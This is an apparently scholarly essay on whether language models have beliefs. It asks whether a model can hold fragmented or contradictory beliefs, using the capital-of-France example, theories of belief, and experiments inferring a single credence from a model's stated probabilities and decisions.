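| 1 | 2¹⁰ | 2¹⁰ |
| 2 | 2⁴⁰ | 2²⁰ |
| 3 | just under 2⁶² | 2³⁰ |
| 20 | 2²⁰⁰ (all of them) | 2²⁰⁰ (all of them) |

If she posits two fragments and sorts the framings into two groups beforehand, she needs the ten answers from one framing in each group. Those twenty answers determine both fragments, and she can then use the account to predict the other 180.

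Real answers are less regular than this. If we let the two-fragment account be wrong about up to ten of the 200 answers, it still allows fewer than 2⁹⁵ patterns, a tiny fraction of the total. So the account can tolerate some noise and remain easy to refute. But a good fit would not show that the fragments are beliefs, because a model instructed to answer half the framings falsely would also fit perfectly.

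### Fragments as real divisions in memory

In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum take the first of Egan's routes. They treat beliefs as representations stored in the mind and fragments as separate stores that the mind can access independently. Contradictory beliefs trigger a revision when they are in the same store, but need not when they are in different ones. New information normally updates one store at a time. Different stores can hold copies of the same belief, and the beliefs with the most copies are the hardest to give up.

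Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue against the view that all of a person's beliefs form a single web, which adjusts as a whole when any of them changes. On that view, someone who accepts a correction should stop using the information it corrects. They point to a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert, who gave people thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth message said that the room where the fire started had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and the next said that it hadn't. Ten minutes later, over 90% of those who had seen the correction remembered it, but 90% still referred to these materials when they answered questions about the fire. One attributed the toxic fumes to "burning paint".

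Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that people put the original claim in one store and the correction in another. Questions about causes then open the first store and questions about corrections the second. This fits the results, but Bendaña and Mandelbaum say the details could be worked out in many ways, and the study alone doesn't show why the mind would use those two stores. Here the elicitation conditions come from the answers they are meant to explain, which is Norby's objection.

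Their general rules are speculative, but they do better because they let us predict, before anyone has answered a question, which information will be available. They propose that the mind searches its stores by headings, which are usually places. Someone who learns the word "pusillanimous" in a café called Bar Bert should recall it faster when something reminds her of the café. If a friend in another café, Cafe Cat, later tells her something about Bar Bert, that information goes into the store for Cafe Cat, but hearing "Bar Bert" should normally open the store for Bar Bert. When no heading fits, the mind tries a store headed by something else in the surroundings, then a recently used store, and finally the largest one.

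A 2008 memory experiment by Hupbach and colleagues gives them some support. Participants memorised a list of twenty objects and later learned a second list. Before the second list, the experimenters reminded one group of the first and took them back to the room where they had learned it. When later recalling the first list, this group wrongly included many objects from the second, but they did not make the opposite mistake. A group that learned the second list in a new room without a reminder made fewer mistakes, about equally in both directions. Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that the reminder reopened the first store, so the second list went into it.

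They also predict that when two conflicting stores are open at once, the mind will delete the weaker belief or isolate it elsewhere, and merge the two stores into one consistent store. This prediction would need changing for a language model, because an ordinary conversation doesn't change the model's weights. The model could reconcile two answers in one conversation and still give both in later ones.

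It is less clear that the evidence requires separate stores. Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between two stores that the mind opens one at a time and a single store that it can only partly search. They admit they have no idea how to tell poor organisation from poor search. *Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind* turns this into a dilemma. If beliefs are dispositions, fragments merely restate the behaviour they are supposed to explain. If beliefs are stored representations, differences in access explain the behaviour, and fragments add nothing. In *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, Murez tries to answer a similar charge that fragments are "either explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted".

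Sommer and Lombrozo, in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, explain people's inconsistency entirely by which beliefs come to mind. Checking all of one's beliefs against each other would take too much computation, so they expect inconsistency by default and think consistency needs explaining. They asked 500 people sets of three questions, such as whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals and whether all mammals have hair. In this order, 20.5% of participants gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8% in the reverse order, where the earlier questions bring the relevant facts to mind. Many of those who had contradicted themselves changed an answer when they saw all three together, usually in a way that could remove the conflict.

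Sommer and Lombrozo doubt that fragments can easily explain this. If fragments correspond to topics, all three beliefs about whales and mammals should be in the same fragment, where the conflict would trigger a revision. If every statement has its own fragment, the fragments explain nothing. Having one fragment for each framing has the same problem.

They also propose three criteria for showing that someone holds inconsistent beliefs at the same time. The person must give conflicting answers without learning anything new in between, the answers must plausibly be beliefs and not guesses, and the person must acknowledge the conflict. By these strict criteria, they found inconsistency in only 8% of the 274 participants in their second experiment. The capital-of-France case fails the first criterion, because the encyclopedia sentence gives the model new information before its second answer. A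 model that names different capitals in English and Swahili, with no false sentence in either prompt, could meet that criterion.

### Conditions for a useful attribution

The count and these disputes suggest six conditions that an account of fragments must meet if it is to explain a model's answers:

1. It uses few fragments compared with the number of contexts it covers.
2. It states the elicitation conditions in advance, without referring to the answers it is trying to predict.
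3. Each fragment is consistent.
4. It predicts answers and choices that nobody used to construct it.
5. Some interventions change one fragment and leave the other as it was.
6. It says what will happen when a single context brings both fragments to bear.

The third condition rules out no combination of answers when the questions are logically independent, as they were in the count. Suppose we ask whether Paris is the capital of France, whether New York is, and whether the capital is in Europe. If France has exactly one capital and the cities stay where they are, only four of the eight combinations of yes and no are consistent. A model that says yes to both New York and Europe in the same context doesn't have a consistent fragment there in which New York is the capital. Related questions can therefore test whether a fragment is consistent, which a list of unrelated facts can't do.

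The fourth condition includes choices because a fragment should guide what a believer does as well as what she says. A model might name New York as the capital of France and still plan a trip to Paris for someone who needs to visit its parliament. A New York fragment that covered both tasks would predict New York for both. The comparison also has to include simpler accounts, since a second fragment should improve predictions by enough to justify the extra complexity. Smolin and Wilder make this kind of comparison when they test a second latent dimension.

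To test the fifth condition, a researcher could take a model that gives the right capital in English and the wrong one in Swahili, and train it further on the correct sentence in Swahili. She could then ask related questions in both languages. If the Swahili fragment is real, the model's Swahili answers about embassies and the seat of government should change too, while its English answers should stay the same. If only the sentence she trained on changes, she has altered one response and not the supposed fragment as a whole.

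For the sixth, she could ask for the capital in both languages in a single prompt. The model might give only one answer, give both without comment, or point out the conflict and correct itself. Any of these results could fit a divided belief state, so unless the account predicts one of them beforehand, it can't be wrong about what happens when a prompt draws on both fragments.

### The reversal curse

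Berglund and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" may fail on "B is A", which they called the reversal curse. For example, after training on the invented sentence "The mayor of Ardale is Ines Brandt", a model might be able to name the mayor of Ardale but not the town whose mayor is Ines Brandt. Current models may not fail in the same way.

If each town has one mayor and each mayor has one town, both answers express the same proposition, so no single set of possible worlds fits the model, for the same reason that none fitted Lucille. Elga and Rayo's Jack is an even closer match, since he could get from his neighbour's name to her apartment number but not from the number to her name. Dividing the worlds by questions helps here, unlike in the France case. "Who is the mayor of Ardale?" groups the worlds by mayor and "Where is Ines Brandt mayor?" groups them by town, so a model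 could have one belief state that settles one of these questions and a second belief state that leaves the other question open.

The example also shows how a division can explain a model's answers rather than only redescribe them. We can use the direction of the training sentence to predict which question a model should be able to answer, including for thousands of facts we haven't tested. However, this is still a case of missing information, like Lucille's, and not of two incompatible maps, like Lewis's. If the model guessed the wrong town, its answers would conflict, but a guess is not a second belief. We could check whether retrieval is the problem by putting the sentence about the mayor in the prompt and asking the reversed question again. If the model then answers correctly, it can draw the inference, and it failed earlier because it didn't retrieve the fact.

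### Four rivals in the capital-of-France case

Several explanations of the answers "Paris" and "New York" don't involve fragments. The simplest is that the model has one credence and its answers vary because of random noise, in which case the encyclopedia sentence should make no difference. Suppose we run each prompt twenty times and get "Paris" every time without the sentence and "New York" every time with it. If the model had the same chance of saying "Paris" on every run, the probability of this result would be at most (1/2)⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Noise is a much better explanation when both prompts produce a similar mixture of answers.

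A second rival explanation also gives the model a single credence but adds different response rules. It covers cases where the model plays along, staying confident of Paris throughout but reporting what the encyclopedia says. If so, its confidence in Paris should still show up in tasks that the rule doesn't cover.

The model might instead take the prompt as evidence. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds between two possibilities by how many times likelier it is under one than the other. If a model starts with a credence of 0.999 that Paris is the capital and 0.001 that New York is, the encyclopedia sentence would have to be more than 999 times as likely to appear if New York were the capital to make New York the likelier answer. That is hard to defend, since such sentences also turn up in jokes and tests. Updating on evidence also doesn't explain why "Suppose London is the capital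 of France" was among the more persuasive wordings that Du and colleagues tried, because a supposition isn't evidence. But it may be the best explanation when the fact is less familiar and the source more believable.

A change of persona would alter more than one answer. If the sentence leads the model to write as a confused or fictional character, the model might make other mistakes besides New York, including some about countries the prompt never mentioned.

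These accounts make different predictions about what the model will do next, after it has read the sentence about New York:

| Explanation | It has to book a visit to the French parliament | The prompt adds that the encyclopedia is a parody | Someone asks for the capital of Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One credence plus noise | The same mixture of cities as without the sentence | No change | The same answers as without the sentence |
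| One credence, different response rules | Paris, unless the rule also covers bookings | Still "New York", if the rule is to report the text | Rome |
| The prompt as evidence | New York | Back towards "Paris" | Rome |
| A change of persona | Whatever the character would do | Depends on the character | Possibly a wrong answer |
| Two fragments | New York, if the fragment also guides bookings | Still "New York", if the elicitation condition still holds | Rome |

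A researcher can protect three of these accounts from refutation by adjusting their details after seeing the model's answers. To test one, she has to say beforehand which tasks the response rule covers, what the character is like, or what triggers the New York fragment. The answer to a single prompt could then count against it.

Two fragments and one credence with different response rules are the hardest to tell apart. A booking in Paris would favour the response rule, but a booking in New York might only mean that the rule covers bookings too. A model that played along thoroughly enough would choose, plan and answer related questions as though New York were the capital, and could meet all six conditions. Norby's example of the gold tooth raises the same problem, because the listener could keep up his polite acceptance throughout the conversation. To say that the model believes New York is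 the capital rather than just going along with the prompt, we need an account of what makes a state a belief.

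## Why we credit people with beliefs, and how much of that reason applies to a machine

People routinely attribute beliefs to one another without a theory of what a belief is. Suppose Ana tells a ticket clerk that she needs a train to Paris for a meeting at the French parliament. The clerk concludes that she believes the parliament is in Paris. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for this capacity to explain and predict what others do by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to them.

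The clerk can't see Ana's beliefs, but he has good grounds for his conclusion. It helps him predict that she will complain if he sells her a ticket to Lyon, and ask about buses if there is a strike. He can also reason by analogy with himself, since he travels to places where he believes he will find what he wants. The analogy is fair because Ana has the same kind of brain, and she too learned to talk among other people and the things they were talking about. Finally, what she does agrees with what she says, since she names Paris and then pays to go there.

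### What carries over to a language model

Prediction is the reason that applies best to a language model. Anyone who assumes that a model believes Paris is the capital of France can predict its answers to new questions, such as where a new ambassador to France should look for a flat. But the same predictions follow if we assume only that the model writes what well-informed people would write. People with beliefs wrote its training text, so we would expect it to sound like a believer whether or not it is one. Successful predictions are therefore weaker evidence of belief for a model than for Ana.

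The analogy with oneself applies less well to a model. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, adapt an image from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who compared speakers of one language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants. The twigs inside can differ completely. A language model behaves outwardly like a human speaker, but its structure is nothing like a brain's. The clerk assumes that Ana's behaviour has the same sort of cause as his own, but we have good reason to doubt that a model's behaviour does.

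A different structure doesn't show that a model has no beliefs. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who says we could infer that a lifelong pen-pal had a mind without ever seeing him. Harnad thinks it would be arbitrary to deny a mind to a machine that kept up the same correspondence, just because it was a machine. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we should by default attribute a mind to anything that seems coherent, knowledgeable and engaged, and withdraw the attribution if we find a good reason to. But letters were such good evidence of a mind partly because only people could write them. They are weaker evidence now that a network trained on human text can write them too.

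Someone who keeps investing in the stock market shows that she expects it to rise, even if she never says so. When Levinstein and Herrmann wrote, models could only generate text, so there was almost no evidence of whether their actions matched their words. Developers have since connected models to browsers and other software, so a model can now book the trip it recommends. This provides some of the missing evidence, although the model, unlike the investor, isn't spending its own money.

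Levinstein and Herrmann also point out that a model can base its answer on anything the prompt includes or leaves out, so a researcher can't escape the situation the prompt sets up by rewording it. Economists raise a similar problem about experiments on people, who may draw sensible conclusions from how an experimenter frames a question. But we can also watch people when nobody is asking them anything, whereas a model does nothing until it receives a prompt.

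### Three theories of what a belief is

These grounds help us decide when to attribute a belief, but they don't establish what makes the attribution true. Philosophers disagree about that, and their theories have different implications for what counts as evidence and whether one believer can hold contradictory beliefs.

According to interpretationism, to have beliefs is to be well predicted and explained as a rational believer. Davidson, Daniel Dennett and Lewis all defended versions of it. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), Lewis imagined that we knew every physical fact about a man called Karl and had to work out what he believed and wanted. Roughly, the right answer gives Karl the beliefs that his evidence would make reasonable and the desires that would make sense of his actions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that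 patterns in a system's overall behaviour are enough on this view, and nothing inside it has to correspond to each belief. Dennett gave the example of a designer who complained that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark predicted the program's moves, although no part of its code stated such a rule.

An interpretationist therefore looks for evidence in behaviour, across as many situations as possible. DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that this standard is too generous and leads us to attribute mental states to artificial systems that lack them. The standard gives less support for attributing contradictory beliefs, because an interpreter looks for the reading that makes the most sense of the behaviour. When the model answers "New York" after the encyclopedia sentence, an interpreter can suppose that it believes the answer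 is Paris and is reporting the text. She has no reason to attribute contradictory beliefs as long as a consistent reading explains the behaviour just as well.

Dispositionalists hold that to have a belief is to be disposed to act, speak and react in the ways typical of it. Schwitzgebel describes someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. She says so if asked, refuses to wear them, recoils at the sight of them, and thinks less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. These dispositions hold only when other things are equal. She might keep quiet to spare the friend's feelings, or wear dungarees herself to put off a suitor. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is simply someone who acts and reacts as extraverts do, whatever goes on in her brain to produce the pattern.

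Schwitzgebel defends this by imagining two friends, Trina and Jordan, who have the same dispositions but quite different internal structures. If we said that only Trina "believes" that dungarees are hideous, we would need another word for what the two share, because we use it to decide which birthday presents to avoid. We would soon use the new word more than the old one. But Schwitzgebel counts conscious reactions, such as revulsion, among the dispositions, so he thinks a system without experiences could at best be a borderline believer.

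Contradictory beliefs fit badly into this theory. Someone who fully believes that Paris is the capital is disposed to deny that New York is, so they cannot also have all the dispositions of someone who fully believes that New York is the capital. Schwitzgebel calls cases with mixed dispositions "in-between". A model that answered "Paris" in half of all contexts and "New York" in the other half would be in between on both beliefs, much like Elga and Rayo's witness.

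Representationalists hold that having a belief means storing an internal representation that plays the right causal role. A system can store two conflicting representations, so on this view it can in principle hold contradictory beliefs. But it is hard to show that each representation exists and plays that role. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use grammar to illustrate how researchers can test for this. A model that reads "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", so it may represent the subject as plural. Researchers first check whether a probe, a small classifier trained for the purpose, can detect this information in the model's activations. They then remove the information and see whether the model starts to get its verbs wrong.

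The state must also be capable of being mistaken. If the model uses a plural verb after a singular subject, a probe should show that the activations mark the subject as plural, and changing them to mark it as singular should correct the verb. A state can be mistaken only if it has a function, such as tracking grammatical number. Many philosophers think functions come from a history of selection, which for a model would be its training.

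Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, assessed language models against several theories of representation and concluded that the models do represent the world. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers used probes to identify from its activations whether each square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. But Goldstein and Levinstein think that belief also requires robust dispositions to act, and they found the evidence for these suggestive but inconclusive. For them, the answer depends crucially on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as steps towards a goal. A very unstable model might therefore have many representations of the world without having any beliefs.

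### Davidson on irrationality and the divided mind

Davidson gave the classic argument that a belief can't exist on its own. Suppose someone tells us that Paris is the capital of France, but also that France is a cheese, that capitals are made of wood, and that nobody could visit Paris. We would suspect that we had misunderstood her words, rather than credit her with one true belief about Paris and several odd ones. A belief is about Paris only because it fits with many others, most of them sensible, so we can't attribute one belief to a person without attributing a large and broadly coherent set.

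This makes irrationality hard to describe. In "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), Davidson borrows Freud's example of a man who finds a branch on a park path and throws it into a hedge so nobody will trip over it. On his way home, he worries that the branch is sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off his tram, goes back, and returns it to the path. He has a reason for each step. To make the case irrational, Davidson supposes that the man thought it better, all things considered, not to go back, but went anyway. If we explain his return by finding a good enough reason for it, we are no longer describing something irrational. But if we freely attribute such lapses to him, we lose the coherent background that entitled us to say he believed anything.

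Davidson's solution relies on the difference between causes and reasons. A gardener who wants company grows a beautiful flower, and his neighbour comes in to look at it. The gardener's wish caused the visit, but it wasn't the neighbour's reason for coming. This is ordinary between two people, but in an irrational person something similar happens within one mind. The man's wish to move the branch made him ignore his better judgement without giving him any reason to ignore it. Davidson concludes that we must divide the mind into parts, each coherent enough to contain beliefs and desires, and allow one part to affect another as the gardener affected his neighbour. In a later essay, "Deception and Division", he places a boundary between any two obviously conflicting beliefs.

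In Lewis's account, fragments of a person's beliefs guide behaviour one at a time, whereas in Davidson's, parts of the mind can operate at the same time. Lewis's account suits a language model whose answers differ from one prompt to the next. Davidson's would suit a single response whose written reasoning supports Paris but whose final answer is New York.

Davidson's argument also gives a reason to require each fragment to be consistent, because without a coherent set of beliefs around it, the answer "New York" would not express a belief. But the argument doesn't specify where the boundaries between fragments are. If we draw one wherever two answers conflict, Norby's complaint applies again.

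### How much incoherence an attribution can survive

Dennett discusses a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents a glass. A customer gives him a quarter, and he hands back 11 cents instead of 13. We could say that he believes 25 minus 12 is 11, or that he has miscounted the coins, but either explanation may clash with other things he says and does. Dennett argues that there may be no fact about exactly which mistaken belief he has. He still obviously believes that he is selling lemonade and that the customer paid with a quarter.

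Contradictions are often confined to one subject. The people who contradicted themselves in Sommer and Lombrozo's experiment still had beliefs about whales. Schwitzgebel treats models similarly. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that it was cobalt. He thinks we would probably be wrong to say the model had a settled view on this, even in a weakened sense of "belief". But he found that models of that period gave very stable answers about the capital of France. Newer models may well answer questions about the periodic table more reliably, but we would still have to judge them subject by subject.

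An interpreter can therefore credit a speaker with a belief even if the speaker is quite incoherent about other things. If the speaker gives conflicting answers about the subject of the belief itself, the interpreter can do this only if the answers follow a pattern rather than conflicting at random, so that one coherent state fits the answers in some circumstances and a different one fits the answers in others.

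### Whether models ought to be coherent

*Are language models rational?* asks whether a model that contradicts itself has done anything wrong. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she falls short of standards of rationality that apply to her. Those standards don't apply to a toaster at all, so it is arational rather than irrational.

The paper argues that a false belief is defective, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is the head chef at a French restaurant. A pre-trained model has only learned to predict text, so its internal states work properly if they help it do that. If a false but simpler picture of the world helped most, its falsehood would not be a defect. The paper concludes that even an accurate internal picture of the world would not consist of beliefs. We also shouldn't expect such a model to be coherent, because it learns from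 text that is full of contradictions, while people learn from the world, which contains none.

Later training can change this. When human raters reward truthful answers, being true becomes part of the function of the model's internal states. Those states can then be beliefs, and contradictions among them are faults. Connecting a model to a camera, or training it on text that developers chose because it was true, might have the same effect. The paper acknowledges that raters actually reward what they believe to be true, but notes that a similar doubt arises about human perception, which may only show us how things appear.

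The line between pre-trained models and assistants is open to challenge. Evolution selected human brains for reproductive success, so if selection alone set the standard, a false belief that helped our ancestors have children would not be defective. The natural reply is that evolution gave us states whose function is to track the truth, because tracking the truth was useful. It is unclear why this reply should work for us and not for a pre-trained model, which might also have states whose function is to track facts about France, because doing so helps it predict text.

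To measure a model's coherence, we need to know how strongly it believes things. The paper proposes asking "Is it the case that p?" and adding up the probabilities the model gives to every way of assenting, such as "yes" and "indeed". This total is as(p), and the corresponding total for dissent is ds(p). The model's credence in p is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose the model gives assent a probability of 0.6, dissent 0.2 and evasive replies 0.2. Leaving out the evasive replies, its credence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. In Elga and Rayo's tables, the credences in p and not-p within a row always add up to 1. Here they don't have to, because a model might say yes both when asked whether p and when asked whether not-p. A contradiction could then show up as two credences that add up to more than 1.

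Such a result would be a fault in a model that aims at the truth. Suppose its credence is 0.7 that Paris is the capital of France and also 0.7 that it isn't. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between credences and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. Whichever proposition is true, the model scores 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, but with a credence of 0.5 in each it would score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. It could therefore become more accurate without learning anything about Paris. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that any credences that break the laws of probability can be improved in this way.

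The measure treats a "yes" as sincere, so it can't detect lying, as the paper acknowledges. If we put the encyclopedia sentence before the question, the measured credence in Paris might fall whether the model had changed its belief or was only answering as if the sentence were true. Millière and Buckner also report a more general objection from Keeling and Street, who see no reliable way to infer credences in propositions from the probabilities of words.

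Even if coherence norms apply to assistants, it is hard to tell whether a particular contradiction breaks them. An assistant may contradict itself because it is irrational, or because it has accurately learned contradictory text. *Are language models rational?* suggests telling these causes apart by training new models on text whose incoherence researchers control. In related experiments, a model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent its training text was. The paper doesn't apply norms for updating beliefs to current models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system that can't perceive. If that is right, we can't assume that the encyclopedia sentence is evidence for the model as it would be for a person.

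### The argument that models only predict text

Perhaps the most familiar argument against attributing beliefs to language models is that they only predict text. Bender and colleagues (2021) called them stochastic parrots, which put together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. Shanahan (2022) argued that a bare language model represents only which words tend to follow which, so it "knows" that Burundi is south of Rwanda only in the sense that Wikipedia does.

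As with human evolution, the goal of training doesn't determine how a model achieves it. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a model to an investor who cares only about profit but needs beliefs about companies to make one. But some environments put little pressure on a system to form accurate beliefs, or any beliefs, so they regard whether models have them as a largely empirical question. The two methods they tested for reading beliefs off a model's activations performed badly. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the parrot argument and the argument that a system without senses can't connect its words to things.

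Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to predict the next word does nothing but predict the next word. They add that this inference overlooks the later training that turns a predictor into an assistant.

Grzankowski and colleagues question whether the two explanations conflict. We can explain every movement Ana makes at the ticket office by her neurons, but we don't conclude that her beliefs had nothing to do with it. "It multiplies matrices" and "it believes Paris is the capital" might likewise describe one system at two levels. They add that we can explain anything a model writes as text prediction, so the explanation does little to help us predict what it will write next. This seems slightly unfair to the sceptic, because we can predict some mistakes from knowing which texts are common. In an old riddle, a car crash kills a boy's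 father, and the surgeon can't operate on the boy because he is her son. Grzankowski and colleagues note that models kept answering that the surgeon was the boy's mother even when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died.

### Imitation and our habit of seeing minds

A sceptic can accept all this and still say that a model sounds like a believer because it imitates believers. This objection is strong for some mental states. A system can describe a toothache without having one, and Grzankowski and colleagues accept that learning from people's descriptions of their experiences may fully explain why a model describes experiences of its own. The objection is weaker for belief, because imitating a believer well requires some of what a believer has. A system can't keep answering new questions about France correctly without information about France.

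However, a model can represent a view without holding it. To continue a conspiracy theorist's post, it needs to represent what conspiracy theorists think, but it doesn't have to agree. "Paris" could be what a well-informed writer would say, and "New York" what someone who trusted the encyclopedia would say, while the model held neither view. So imitation is a more serious problem for the claim that a model holds two beliefs than for the claim that it represents two answers.

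Sceptics often cite models' inconsistent answers to support the objection. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a tutor who thinks a student understands arithmetic until the student does no better than chance on other teachers' tests. But they warn that failures can have other causes. Models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", probably because they receive words in chunks and not as letters. People make odd mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although they know that the story is about Noah. We don't conclude that they have no beliefs about the Bible, or that they also believe that Moses built the Ark. Anyone who says that a model has two contradictory beliefs relies on the same inconsistency that sceptics use to argue that it has no beliefs.

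People are also quick to see minds in machines, and this habit would mislead us about a very simple chatbot. Grzankowski and colleagues nevertheless give it some weight, mainly as evidence about what "belief" means. If people readily apply the word to chatbots, anyone who claims it could never apply to them has to explain why so many people misuse it. The researchers restrict this argument to states such as belief, which we can understand in undemanding terms, and are more cautious about consciousness. If a model has an internal state with the right content and causal role, it has what they call an F-belief, after the philosopher Jerry Fodor, even if human beliefs involve more.

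Cappelen and Dever defend a much bolder view in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). As Millière and Buckner summarise it, they start from the everyday fact that models answer our questions. Answering a question requires beliefs and intentions, they argue, so anyone who accepts that models answer questions should accept that they have beliefs and intentions too. A sceptic may reply that "answer" is just a convenient word here, as when we say that a recorded message tells callers the opening hours. Conflicting answers also complicate the argument. If answering "Paris" and answering "New York" each required a matching belief, any misleading prompt could give a model contradictory beliefs. Cappelen and Dever can avoid this by insisting that beliefs come in whole networks, but then we have to look well beyond an answer to find out which belief lies behind it.

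### Quasi-belief and belief*

Some philosophers have introduced new terms so that they can discuss the question without first agreeing on a theory of belief. In his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, at the Simons Foundation, David Chalmers described the models we interact with as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. In his paper of the same name, a system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists offer the same formula as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. He thinks that models are consistent enough to have many quasi-beliefs, though not on subjects where their answers are unstable.

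The term is useful because it lets a travel company ask whether its booking assistant quasi-believes that the French parliament is in Paris without first settling whether machines have minds. But Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that we will eventually have to decide whether a quasi-belief is a real one. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that kept prompting its users to say more, could count as quasi-desiring to know about them, yet the difference between ELIZA and a language model seems to him to be more than a matter of degree. Chalmers uses the prefix "quasi" to leave open whether the belief is real, but a reader may take it to mean that the belief is fake.

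Schwitzgebel's term is "belief*", which is belief without any requirement of consciousness. Roughly, a language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it meets five conditions:

- It consistently says so when asked.
- It often says so, or something that fits, when the fact bears on another question.
- It rarely denies it or claims not to know.
- It combines the fact with its other beliefs* to reach obvious conclusions when they matter to what it is writing.
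- It keeps doing all this unless it receives new evidence.

He deliberately leaves the conditions vague and thinks an attribution only has to be good enough for the purpose at hand. He also expects the asterisk to disappear. If someone moves the pills while a nursing robot is out of the room, and the robot then goes to the old drawer, we will naturally say it thinks the pills are still there. People who talk like this every day may eventually mean it literally, and the meaning of "belief" will then have changed. That would settle how we use the word, but people could still disagree about whether the robot is conscious.

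Neither "quasi-belief" nor "belief*" makes it easier to attribute contradictory beliefs. A quasi-belief depends on interpretation, so it raises the same questions about coherence as Davidson's theory. To believe* that New York is the capital, a model has to say so consistently across all its contexts, but then it would deny that Paris is the capital too often to believe* that as well. We could apply the five conditions separately to two groups of prompts, but that would mean positing two fragments, which would have to pass the same tests as any others. If the encyclopedia sentence counts as new evidence, the fifth condition allows the model to revise its belief* without holding two at once.

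## Tests of whether one belief state predicts a model's answers and choices

Suppose a model thinks there is a 25% chance that a patient has kidney disease. That belief should affect the probability it states, whether it recommends a test, and which bets on the diagnosis it would take. Someone who sees a few of these answers should be able to predict the rest. If the answers came from unrelated habits, or from separate belief states that disagreed about the patient, a single probability wouldn't be enough to predict them all.

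Smolin and Wilder tested this with nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the game of Werewolf, where some players have a secret role, it reads a transcript and judges whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the scientific domain, it judges which of two versions of a survey experiment produced the higher average response.

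For every case, the model gave 16 outputs, each in response to a separate prompt. Three prompts ask how likely the event is, with the answer given as a number, a rating on a five-point scale, or a choice between five ranges. The other 13 ask for a decision. One of these is a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 present four levels of risk in three framings. For example, one prompt tells the model to screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%. Another says that missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm. A third offers a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. The bet is worth taking when 4z > 1 − z, where z is the probability of disease, so all three prompts imply the same 20% threshold.

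### From a degree of belief to a choice

Smolin and Wilder treat z as the model's degree of belief about a case. Nobody observes z directly, so they infer it from the model's outputs. For a yes/no decision, their equation is

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0.

Here logit(z) is the logarithm of the odds, z/(1 − z), and aⱼ = 1 means the model chooses the option that makes sense if the event is likely, such as accepting the bet. The number αⱼ measures how readily the model chooses that option in response to prompt j, and βⱼ measures how sharply its choice depends on z. In the equation for stated probabilities, the model's answer varies randomly around z, which puts z on the ordinary probability scale.

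Because βⱼ is positive, a higher z always makes the model more likely to accept the bet. Someone who thinks a disease more likely has more reason to bet on it, so a number that didn't behave this way would be a poor candidate for a degree of belief. Requiring a monotone relation also keeps the account from fitting every possible set of answers. A real number can have any number of digits, so without restrictions z could be a code in which the first digit records the answer to the first prompt, the second digit the answer to the second, and so on.

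Suppose, for example, that β is 2 and that the model's thresholds are exactly those in its instructions. The odds that it accepts a bet are then the square of the ratio of the odds of z to the odds of the threshold. If z is 0.25, its odds are 1/3, and the odds of a 20% threshold are 1/4. The ratio is 4/3 and its square is 16/9, so the model accepts with a probability of 16/25, or 0.64.

An observer doesn't know z, but thinks it is equally likely to be 0.05, 0.25 or 0.5. She sees the model accept the bet with a 10% threshold and decline the one with a 33.3% threshold.

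| Possible z | Accepts at 10% | Declines at 33.3% | Does both | Accepts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.94 |

The numbers under "Does both" add up to 1, so by Bayes' rule they are also her new probabilities for the three values of z. She can now calculate the probability that the model will accept the bet with the 20% threshold, which she hasn't seen it consider. It is 0.18 × 0.04 + 0.62 × 0.64 + 0.20 × 0.94, or about 0.59. Smolin and Wilder do the same with a continuous range of values for z. They estimate each α and β from one set of cases and test their predictions on another.

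### How well a single number predicts

For the most capable models, a single number predicted the outputs well. Smolin and Wilder predicted the decisions from the three likelihood answers, and the likelihood answers from the decisions. The concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, so for two cases where the model gave different answers, the prediction ranked them correctly 80 to 95% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The predictions accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in the outputs (R²). Less capable models scored much lower.

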